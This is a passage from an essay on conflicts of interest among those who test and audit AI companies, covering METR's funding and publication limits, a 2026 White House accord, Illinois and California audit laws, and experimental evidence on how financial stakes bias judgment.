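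The experiment is the best evidence that structural remedies can work, but it doesn't show which part of the package was responsible, because every plant under the new rules got the lottery, the pool and the repeat measurements together. Fear of being caught by the repeat measurements might explain the whole improvement, in which case the source of the fee hardly mattered. The fixed fee was also higher than what most plants had been paying, and some auditors may previously have earned too little to do the work properly. To separate the effects of the lottery, the pool and the repeat measurements, the researchers would have needed eight groups, one for each combination, with only about 59 plants in each. A regulator can copy the whole package without knowing which part works, but an AI company that adopts only one part cannot promise the same results.

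Gujarat's auditors also seem to have had a different problem from the one Bazerman and his co-authors described. A chimney reading leaves little room for interpretation, and an auditor who reports a plant as just below the limit year after year presumably knows the reports are false. The new rules corrected false reports, so they provide little evidence about auditors who sincerely believe a biased conclusion.

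### Who pays the people who test AI models

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents could lose control of them, has gone further than most outside evaluators to avoid depending on the companies it assesses. Its funding comes mainly from donations by individuals and foundations, with some from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, which rules out most of the money that Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity.

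This rule is costly for an AI safety group, and stricter than that of some similar organisations. AVERI, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to promote audits of AI companies, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of those companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that these employees know where the problems are and want more accountability. Even if he is right about their motives, accepting their donations gives AVERI a reason not to offend them.

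Other evaluators sell their services. Irregular, a venture-backed security company, charges AI developers to test their models. A company with paying clients can grow faster than a charity and may attract better engineers, but it has the same conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had.

METR's rule does not remove every financial tie. Its donors include people from Jane Street, a trading firm that reportedly bought Anthropic shares in 2024. It also receives money from pooled funds, whose managers decide where to send donors' gifts. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund without naming METR, it would be unclear whether the employee had directed the money to METR. These ties are much weaker than a fee from an AI company, because the donors cannot decide whether METR gets to test the company's next model.

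AI companies give the evaluator METR access to their models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It discloses this support, but a company could still withdraw it after a harsh report. METR would then have to pay for tokens or do less work, and it could not buy access to the company's unreleased models.

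Staff can have an interest in the companies too. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, so it has to compete with AI companies for them. An evaluator who might want a better-paid job at one of those companies has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR aims to remove conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

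### What METR may publish

An evaluator's independent funding is of limited use if the company being evaluated decides what the public can read. METR's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned against treating this work as an audit of GPT-4 or Claude, because METR had not had enough access for a proper evaluation and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release.

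Evaluators' access has improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which confidential evidence could appear in the public one. Some restriction is reasonable, since details of how a model could evade its developers might help someone misuse the model. But a company can also use its approval to remove a finding because it is embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which reason applied.

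METR also has to keep secrets from most of its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including which company built it, and that they refer to it by a codename. This keeps companies willing to share information, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice if a researcher has become too sympathetic to a company.

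A better agreement would let the company remove specified kinds of technical detail but not conclusions. If the two sides disagreed about a deletion, a third party that neither could dismiss would decide. METR could also state how many passages each company had removed and why.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed closer access for evaluators from outside organisations. He committed Anthropic to embedding them in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

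Unlike a panel, an embedded evaluator would not have to depend on the company's summary. She could see warning signs as they appear and ask the engineers about them informally. She could also watch how the company uses a model internally before releasing it, which an evaluator who arrives shortly before the launch would miss.

But working in the same building makes it harder to stay detached. Andersen's auditors had permanent offices at Enron's headquarters. American bank regulators similarly assign teams of examiners to work full time on a single large bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and reported that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. The examiners were paid by the Fed and held no shares in the banks they supervised, so the lack of a financial tie had not been enough to keep them detached.

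The value of the September promises therefore depends more on the terms of the evaluator's posting than on where she works. Her employer, not the AI company, should choose and pay her. The company should be unable to end her posting early, and after two or three years she should be posted to another AI company. She also needs the right to take a serious warning to someone outside, such as a government agency. Without that right, she would know more than METR's researchers do now but might be able to tell the public less.

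### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement that gives outside auditors a role at all six companies. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again, and an independent committee of directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

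The four commitments do not define "independent". They do not require the companies to publish the auditor's findings, prohibit the auditor from owning shares, or specify who chooses and pays the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

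That description is fair, but under the accord a company that previously relied only on its own staff now has to find an outsider, and it has publicly accepted that its own tests are not enough. The signatories also conceded that turning the commitments into law might later make sense.

Like the audit committees that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, the board committee can include people who own shares in the company, which is a weakness when the subject is danger to the public. If Anthropic uses its safety and risk committee to meet the accord, for example, an auditor who owns no shares in the company will report to Vas Narasimhan, who holds about $13 million worth.

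### Three state laws

Illinois has the strongest audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

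The company must give the auditor access to all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can make her read the material on its premises and forbid her to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It decides what to redact, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal as far as it safely can.

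The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm. For individual members of the audit team, the Act requires the report to list any conflicts of interest, so an employee who owned Anthropic shares might have to disclose them but not sell them. The more serious limit is that the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the Act, which mostly means writing a safety plan, following it and publishing certain information. If the plan sets a high threshold for calling a model dangerous, the company can follow it and still release a model that a stricter plan would have stopped.

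California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Hiring one is voluntary. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result, and they must be free of the companies' control.

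An earlier version of SB 813 would have helped a company defend itself in court if one of these organisations had certified its model. That would have encouraged companies to get checked, but certificates would have been worth a lot of money, and companies would have looked for whoever gave them most easily. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof that the company was careful. Companies therefore have much less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also much less reason to pay for an assessment at all.

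The companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors who check whether an AI system's controls comply with California law to register with the state from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work. They also may not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count. The audit team may not include anyone who, within the past year, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit.

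Legislators weakened one of the rules on changing jobs. An earlier version barred an auditor from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars her from seeking or accepting a job there only while she is working on the audit, so she can apply the day after she finishes. She may already have that job in mind when she writes her report.

AB 1405 also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead. These rules are detailed and long established, and they restrict close business relationships with audit clients. However, the large accounting firms do a lot of business with AI companies. In 2024, for example, PwC became OpenAI's largest business customer and the first firm to resell its chatbot to other companies. Such a firm might have to choose between selling an AI company's products and auditing that company.

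| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | Who may publish? | Are shares barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a listed company's accounts | A committee of its directors | The company | The auditor's opinion appears in the annual report | Yes, for the firm and the audit team |
| METR's risk assessments | METR and the company agree to work together | Donors; the company supplies free access | METR, but for its first Frontier Risk Report companies approved the use of confidential evidence | METR removes conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
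| White House accord | The company | Left open | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee | No explicit ban |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company, whatever the result | No duty to publish an assessment | No explicit ban; the state considers how the organisation manages conflicts |
| California AB 1405 | The company | The company | The auditor gives the report to the company | If they would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
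| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company, whatever the result | The company publishes a redacted copy | Yes for the audit firm; the report lists individuals' conflicts |

All three state laws let the company choose and pay its auditor. A fee that doesn't depend on the result stops the company from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. In the example of the evaluation firm with a $5 million contract, the firm's expected loss from a harsh report would still be $8 million.

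### A lottery for AI evaluators

A state could address this conflict of interest by copying the audit system tested in Gujarat. For example, six AI companies could each pay $5 million a year into a pool, and a public agency could use the $30 million to pay evaluators and assign them to companies by lottery every two years. A second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the tests. The cost would be small for companies of this size.

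The example shows why the parts might work better together. Suppose the evaluation firm is willing to lie, there is a 20% chance that someone repeats its tests, and being caught would lose it $30 million of business. A false report then costs it $6 million on average. This is less than the $8 million it expects to lose by offending the client with an honest report, so it lies. Once the company cannot choose its evaluator, an honest report costs the firm nothing, and even a small chance of a repeat test makes lying unprofitable. A firm that is honest but biased would not respond to the threat of punishment, though it might learn from seeing where its results differed from someone else's.

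Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a lottery with only four or five names might assign a company an evaluator who lacks the right skills. Companies also reasonably fear that an evaluator who works with all of them will leak secrets to a rival. The agency could let each company reject one name without giving a reason, which would still leave the company with little influence over the final choice.

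Repeat tests would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat. Two engineers who measure the same chimney on similar days should get similar numbers, but two good evaluators may write different instructions for the same model and honestly disagree about whether it can help build a weapon. If the agency punished every disagreement, evaluators would learn to use the same safe methods and might miss new dangers. The agency would need its own experts to judge whether a difference came from carelessness, bias or a better test.

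In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest level, an auditor has limited time and access and takes much of what the company provides on trust. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The public could tell from an audit's level how much it could have found. This would be especially useful under the White House accord, where companies might give their auditors anything from a week with a few documents to a year with access to everything.

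## Whether the remedies change beliefs or only appearances

Taking away a tester's shares could change what she privately thinks about a model, what she writes in her report, or how much others trust her. Each can change without the others. The new rules for Gujarat's pollution auditors, for example, probably improved their reports without changing their beliefs.

### A test for each effect

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals will use a new model in a serious cyberattack within three months of its release, but her shares tempt her to write 10%. To find out what she believes, someone has to ask her in private and reward her for accuracy. One common method offers her a prize, which she wins with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the attack happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't, where *r* is her forecast. Given her belief, a forecast of 30% gives her a 79% chance of the prize,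 and a forecast of 10% gives her a 75% chance. In general, someone who believes the probability is *p* expects to win with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*². This is highest when *r* equals *p*, so she has the best chance of winning if she reports what she believes.

An honest forecast raises the tester's chance of winning a small prize by only four percentage points. She would readily give that up if she feared that her manager would see her forecast, so secrecy probably matters more than the size of the prize.

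A remedy changes beliefs if people who work under it make different private forecasts from similar people who don't. A researcher can test whether it changes reports by comparing the risk estimate a tester signs with the one she gave in private. If she signs 10% but privately says 30%, she is shading her report, and if the two estimates converge once the company pays her in cash instead of shares, the remedy has made her report more honest. Effects on appearance are the easiest to test. A researcher can show the same report to many readers, tell a random half that its author owns no shares, and ask all of them how much they trust it.

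### What a role does to private estimates

The first premise of the argument for structural remedies is that a financial stake biases judgment. Moore and colleagues tested this on 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file about a company for sale. Each agent advised her client and then gave the experimenters a private valuation. She earned an extra $3 if her valuation was within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million.

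The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew that their roles had influenced them, but they estimated that the roles had pushed the two sides only about $1 million apart. The actual gap was $7.8 million.

The form of the agents' pay seems to have mattered little. Some got a flat $9, some earned more if the price moved in their client's favour, and some hoped that the client would reward them with more business. Private valuations did not differ significantly between these schemes, and even the agents on a flat fee leaned towards their clients. This weakens the case for paying safety staff in cash, because it suggests that a tester may favour her employer simply because she works there. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money, because it had only about nine agents for each combination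 of role and pay, and a price swing of $10 million was worth just $5 to an agent.

Moore and colleagues also gave five hard accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is small, but these auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen and their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

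*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied people with more practice at arguing. At four international debating competitions, the organisers randomly assigned 473 debaters to one side of questions such as whether to regret free movement within the European Union. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely it was that certain factual statements were true, and rewarded accuracy with a scoring rule like the one above.

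Debaters rated facts that helped their side about seven percentage points more probable than their opponents did. The two groups had agreed before they knew which side they would argue. After they spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, the gap was still about five points, and the drop was small enough to be due to chance. In the two online competitions, the researchers raised some of the prizes from €5 to €50, but this did not shrink the gap in factual beliefs. If the debaters had only been pretending to believe their own side, the larger prize should have made at least some of them stop.

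These debaters wanted to win, but nobody paid them to favour a side. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment closer to a financial conflict of interest. Participants took an intelligence test and bet on how well they had done. People who knew they could make money by persuading others of their ability became about six percentage points more confident in it, according to the overview in *Self-Persuasion*. They were betting their own winnings on these beliefs, so they seem to have fooled themselves as well.

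None of these participants owned shares. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) randomly assigned financial assets, including shares in Israeli and Palestinian companies, to Israeli voters before the 2015 election and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The researchers sent no political messages, yet the new investors shifted their votes towards parties friendlier to the peace process. One vote cannot move a share price, so nobody could expect to profit from voting this way. The investors had apparently changed their minds. They became less opposed to concessions and thought differently about the economic risks of conflict.

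The investors' new beliefs may have been more accurate than their old ones. People who own shares have a reason to read the business news, and the investors may have learned something true about what conflict costs. Similarly, an employee of an AI company who owns its shares might follow its safety failures more closely than she otherwise would. The experiment is good evidence that owning shares can change what people sincerely think, but it doesn't show whether the change makes their judgment worse.

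The studies support the first premise, though a role or a loyalty can bias people as much as money does. The effect is smaller outside the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues found that, on a common scale, their debaters shifted about a fifth as much as the average participant in earlier laboratory studies. That fits the drug committees, where members with financial ties were only slightly more likely to vote for a drug.

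### The bankers who bought houses

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people assumed that bankers had knowingly sold worthless mortgage securities. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by examining the homes that mid-level managers in securitisation (packaging loans into securities) bought and sold for themselves around 2004 to 2006. A manager who expected a crash would presumably have sold his house, or at least put off buying a bigger one.

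On average the managers did neither. Kling, in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, quotes the finding that they bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones during the boom, and that their property investments did significantly worse. Cheng said in the Tuck School of Business's *What the Bankers Knew* that people should ask whether the bankers "got caught up in the hype of the bubble" rather than whether they had lied.

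A house purchase is a better test of belief than a $3 bonus because the buyer has far more money at stake. But people also buy houses to live in, and a rich person who expects prices to fall may still want a large one. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the study's premise somewhat flimsy and pictured a mansion belonging to the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund known for betting against mortgage securities. The researchers partly addressed this objection by comparing the managers with people in other lines of work, who also need somewhere to live.

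The reason for the managers' confidence is less clear. Their bonuses may have biased them, but optimists about housing may also have been more likely to choose the job. In an early draft, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers, who knew the housing market but worked outside securitisation, did better with their own homes. This suggests that the managers' optimism came from something about their work or the people it attracted, though lawyers may just be more cautious.

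If AI staff resemble these managers, rules against lying will not address most of the problem. Checking their investments would reveal less about their beliefs, however. A researcher who believes that AI is extremely dangerous may still keep her AI shares after she is free to sell them, because she expects the company to make a lot of money before anything goes wrong.

### Whether bias outlasts the stake

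The third premise, that removing the stake removes the bias, matters most for an employee who sells her shares after years of owning them. The best-known evidence comes from a mock lawsuit that Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) used in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two participants played a motorcyclist and the driver he was suing for $100,000. They read the same 27 pages of testimony, predicted what a real judge had awarded, and then tried to settle the case, losing more money the longer they took. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their predictions.

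When participants learned their roles first, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles last. The two sides' predictions of the award were also about $25,500 further apart when they learned their roles first, based on the figures in *Self-Persuasion*. Both groups negotiated with the same incentives, so the difference must have arisen while they were reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of the information. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators also remember more of the facts that help their own side.

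The result has held up only partly. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements among pairs who knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. When they weighed the new data against the old, they gave most of the weight to a model in which timing makes no difference. They still count the replication as a success because the effect was in the same direction. The order in which people learn things probably matters, but much less than the original figures suggest.

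Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Bribing the Self*. Advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission if they chose a particular one. Advisers who knew about the commission before they examined the investments were more likely to convince themselves that the investment with the commission was better. Those who examined the investments first had already formed an opinion, so they would have had to contradict it to take the money with a clear conscience.

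These experiments varied when an incentive arrived, but an employee who divests has an incentive removed. *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving* (Chen and Gesche, 2017) tests that case. Advisers recommended one of three investments to a client, one of them so risky that hardly anyone would sensibly want it. About half of the advisers offered a bonus for recommending the risky investment did so, compared with 4% of those offered no bonus. The experimenters then withdrew the bonus and asked for a second recommendation. The advisers who had been offered the bonus were still almost six times as likely to recommend the risky investment. More of them also chose it for themselves, which suggests that they had come to believe their own advice.

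The debaters' beliefs also lasted. On the second day of the online competitions, after they had argued about other subjects, Schwardmann and colleagues repeated some factual questions from the start of the event. The gap between the sides was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates.

By contrast, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, largely removed a bias after it had formed. They gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students, who knew their roles before reading it, and then asked students in 23 of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only one of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions was about $4,700, compared with $21,800 in the other pairs. In earlier work, simply telling people about the bias had no effect, because they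 expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune, much as the research on bias blindness would predict.

These numbers are small, and an employee who has defended her company for five years has more to unlearn than a student who has defended a motorcyclist for half an hour. But the exercise takes little effort, and a company could require everyone who owns or has sold shares to write the strongest case against releasing a model before giving an opinion on the release.

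Chen and Gesche's advisers reconsidered the same investments, and the debaters answered questions they had already argued about, so neither experiment tested whether people who had lost their incentive would judge a new case fairly. A tester who sells her shares should be able to judge next year's model without the bias if it consists of particular conclusions, but not if it is a general outlook, such as a habit of trusting the company's explanations. Jha and Shayo's investors seem to have acquired something like a general outlook. According to an early abstract of *Valuing Peace*, the researchers also randomly varied when participants had to sell, but people who have learned to see conflict as expensive are unlikely to forget it on the day they sell.

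### When to take the shares away

Because bias can enter while people read the evidence, a tester who has just sold her shares may judge risk differently from one who never held any, although neither has a financial stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester would put the risk of a serious accident at 20% if she had never owned shares, but owning them has lowered her estimate to 12%. If 80% of this shift remains after she sells, as it did overnight among the debaters, the sale removes her conflict of interest but raises her estimate only to 13.6%.

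A company should therefore make these roles equity-free from the day people are hired. It would gain little by promising a tester shares once she moves to another team, because shares she expects to receive can influence her just as shares she already owns can. In *Bribing the Self*, the commission biased advisers before they had received it.

When staff divest later, the company can at least have someone else review the decisions they made before selling. A tester who cleared a model while she owned shares should not review that decision after selling them, because she would be defending her own earlier judgment. She can start on the next model instead.

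A company could also follow the order of events in the mock lawsuit by having testers rate the danger of transcripts before they learn whose model produced them. It would mix transcripts from its own model with transcripts from a rival's and remove the names. This would not work for every test, since an experienced tester may recognise her own company's model from its style. But it would cost little and would help even with staff who refuse to sell.

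People may resist such rules, or follow them without benefiting. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia (2023) let advisers choose whether to learn about their commission before or after judging the product. About 30% preferred to learn about it afterward, which would protect their judgment, while over 40% preferred to learn about it first, which made it easier to fool themselves. The protective order reduced self-serving advice only among those who had wanted it. If the same holds for AI staff, an equity-free role will reduce bias more in candidates who would have chosen it anyway than in those who accept it reluctantly.

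### Could a visible remedy make bias worse?

Disclosure is supposed to let listeners correct for an adviser's interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to guess the value of a jar of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned money for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned money for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who hadn't been told.

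The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice, or because they felt the guessers had been warned and could look after themselves. Cain suggests that the organisational setting can lessen or worsen the shortcomings of disclosure.

One such difference is whether the adviser can get rid of the conflict, which she couldn't do in the coin experiment. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose it, more of them turned it down and then gave better advice. Disclosure seems to help when people can avoid the embarrassment by giving up the interest, but may do harm when they can't. If an AI company published its safety staff's holdings without offering them cash in place of those holdings, it would recreate the coin experiment. If it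 also offered equal pay in cash, some would probably switch so as to have nothing to report.

A structural remedy could license bias in a similar way. A founder who has pledged 80% of her shares may feel that nobody can accuse her of greed, and so examine her own reasoning less carefully. A head of safety who recuses herself from the vote may feel free to push her view hard in the meeting beforehand. There is little direct evidence on this. One of the two explanations for the coin result is that advisers have a reason to exaggerate when they expect listeners to discount their advice. That explanation doesn't apply here, because a tester who gives up her shares should expect listeners to discount her less.

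The danger seems greatest when a remedy is conspicuous but leaves most of the financial interest in place, as a revocable pledge does. A tester paid in cash from the start may also be too sure of her own fairness, but her overconfidence should do less damage because she has less money at stake.

### Is it worth looking trustworthy?

A remedy that changed nobody's beliefs or reports could still be worth having. Outsiders cannot inspect a tester's motives, as Thompson and the majority in *Caperton* both recognised. If a tester with $5 million of the developer's shares correctly says that a model is safe, a hospital that could benefit from it may refuse to believe her. If an evaluator with shares in a rival correctly says that the model is dangerous, the developer can dismiss the warning as sabotage. Removing the shares lets people argue about the evidence rather than the evaluators' motives.

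The opposing argument is that a remedy does harm if it makes people trust a report more without making the report more accurate. Suppose the true risk is 20% and a tester who owns shares reports 10%. A regulator who knows about the shares adjusts her figure to 15%. The tester then announces that she will give most of her shares away one day. She still reports 10%, but the regulator now trusts her figure and stops adjusting it, so his estimate is ten points too low instead of five.

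Each argument is right, but about different remedies. It is reasonable for a remedy to improve appearances if it has done what people think it has done, and a company can help by saying plainly which interests remain. A company that wanted only to look good would say "our testers are independent". Saying "our testers have owned no shares since they joined, but their managers own some" is less reassuring, but it gives the regulator a reason to keep correcting for the managers' interests.

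A regulator can also be too suspicious. One who assumed that every employee was lying would raise every risk estimate so much that he could no longer tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A remedy should raise trust in employees' judgments by about as much as it raises their reliability. Nobody has measured either effect for most of the remedies in use.

### From nine dollars to five million

The participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums, and it is unclear how the results would change if much more money were at stake. More money gives people a stronger reason to deceive themselves, but it might also make the conflict so obvious that they guard against it. Moore and colleagues suggest that money is a "transparently external motive", which people can recognise more easily than loyalty.

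Experience seems to help a little. Debaters with more than the median experience showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs as the others, but they were just as overconfident about the strength of their side's case. Lawyers and law students who take on a client's side are also prone on average to overconfidence and to self-serving judgments of what is fair, according to earlier research described by Stark and Milyavsky.

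Duration also matters. Each debater had a side to defend for about an hour and a quarter, while an employee may hold shares for a decade, among colleagues who hold them too. The bias might grow over that time, but the employee also has years to encounter contrary evidence, whereas the debaters heard only an hour of it.

The largest difference is in feedback. The experimenters knew the judge's award, and the housing crash eventually proved the bankers wrong. A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may never be scored. If no catastrophe happens, the forecast could still have been reasonable, and if one does, the forecaster won't be alive to collect a prize for accuracy. In the laboratory, people stayed biased even though they were paid for accuracy. An AI company employee whose forecasts can never be checked has even less reason to be accurate, apart from her conscience and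 her wish to stay alive. For some people, the wish to stay alive may be a stronger motive than any prize.

Owning shares therefore seems likely to bias some judgments about AI risk, probably by a modest amount in most people. But nobody has measured this in AI companies, and even a modest bias can matter when a decision is close.

### A study that AI companies could run

A company could run a first study in an afternoon. Its staff would read short accounts of how several unnamed models behaved in safety tests. Some accounts would cover the company's own models and the rest a rival's, rewritten in the same style. Each reader would then privately estimate the chance that another laboratory would reproduce the dangerous behaviour, with a prize for accuracy. A random half of the readers would learn before reading who had made each model, and the other half would learn only after answering.

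Suppose that employees who own shares in their company rate its models ten percentage points safer than a rival's when they know who made each model, and that the difference disappears when they learn this only after rating. Knowing the maker has then shifted their estimates by ten points. If the same test shows a shift of eight points among contractors paid in cash, loyalty or familiarity explains most of the effect, and shares explain at most about two points. The company would then have less reason to change how it pays people and more reason to hide the makers' names.

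Contractors differ from employees in other ways, so a better study would use a lottery. The company would ask newly hired safety staff to accept either form of pay, at equal value, and would assign them at random to three groups:

- The first group receives shares and keeps them.
- The second group receives only cash from the first day.
- The third group receives shares, then after two years sells them and receives cash.

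Every few months, all three groups would make private forecasts on about 20 questions whose answers will later be known, such as whether outsiders will defeat a model's safeguards within 90 days of release. If the group with shares forecasts less danger than the group paid in cash, and the cash group turns out to be more accurate, the first premise is true at that company. If the people who sold their shares keep forecasting like those who kept theirs, the third premise is false. Comparing the forecasts with the reports that the same people sign would show whether they shade their reports, and a separate survey could test whether outsiders trust the cash group more.

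If people's average forecasts typically vary by about ten percentage points, and shares shift them by seven points (the gap between the debaters), the study would need about 33 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a shift a third as large would take about 300 in each group, so several companies would have to pool their staff.

The study could still understate the effect of shares, because people who agree to a lottery may care less about money than those who refuse. The organisers would have to leave out questions whose outcomes the testers could influence. They would also have to ask about small, frequent failures, because nobody can score forecasts of extinction. But they could ask about extinction without a prize, and see whether the groups differ in the same direction as on the scored questions.

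An outside body should collect the forecasts and show managers only the averages, because forecasters may not say what they believe if their managers can read their individual answers. It should also publish its analysis plan before the first forecast and publish the results whatever they are, because the executives who would otherwise decide whether to release them own shares.
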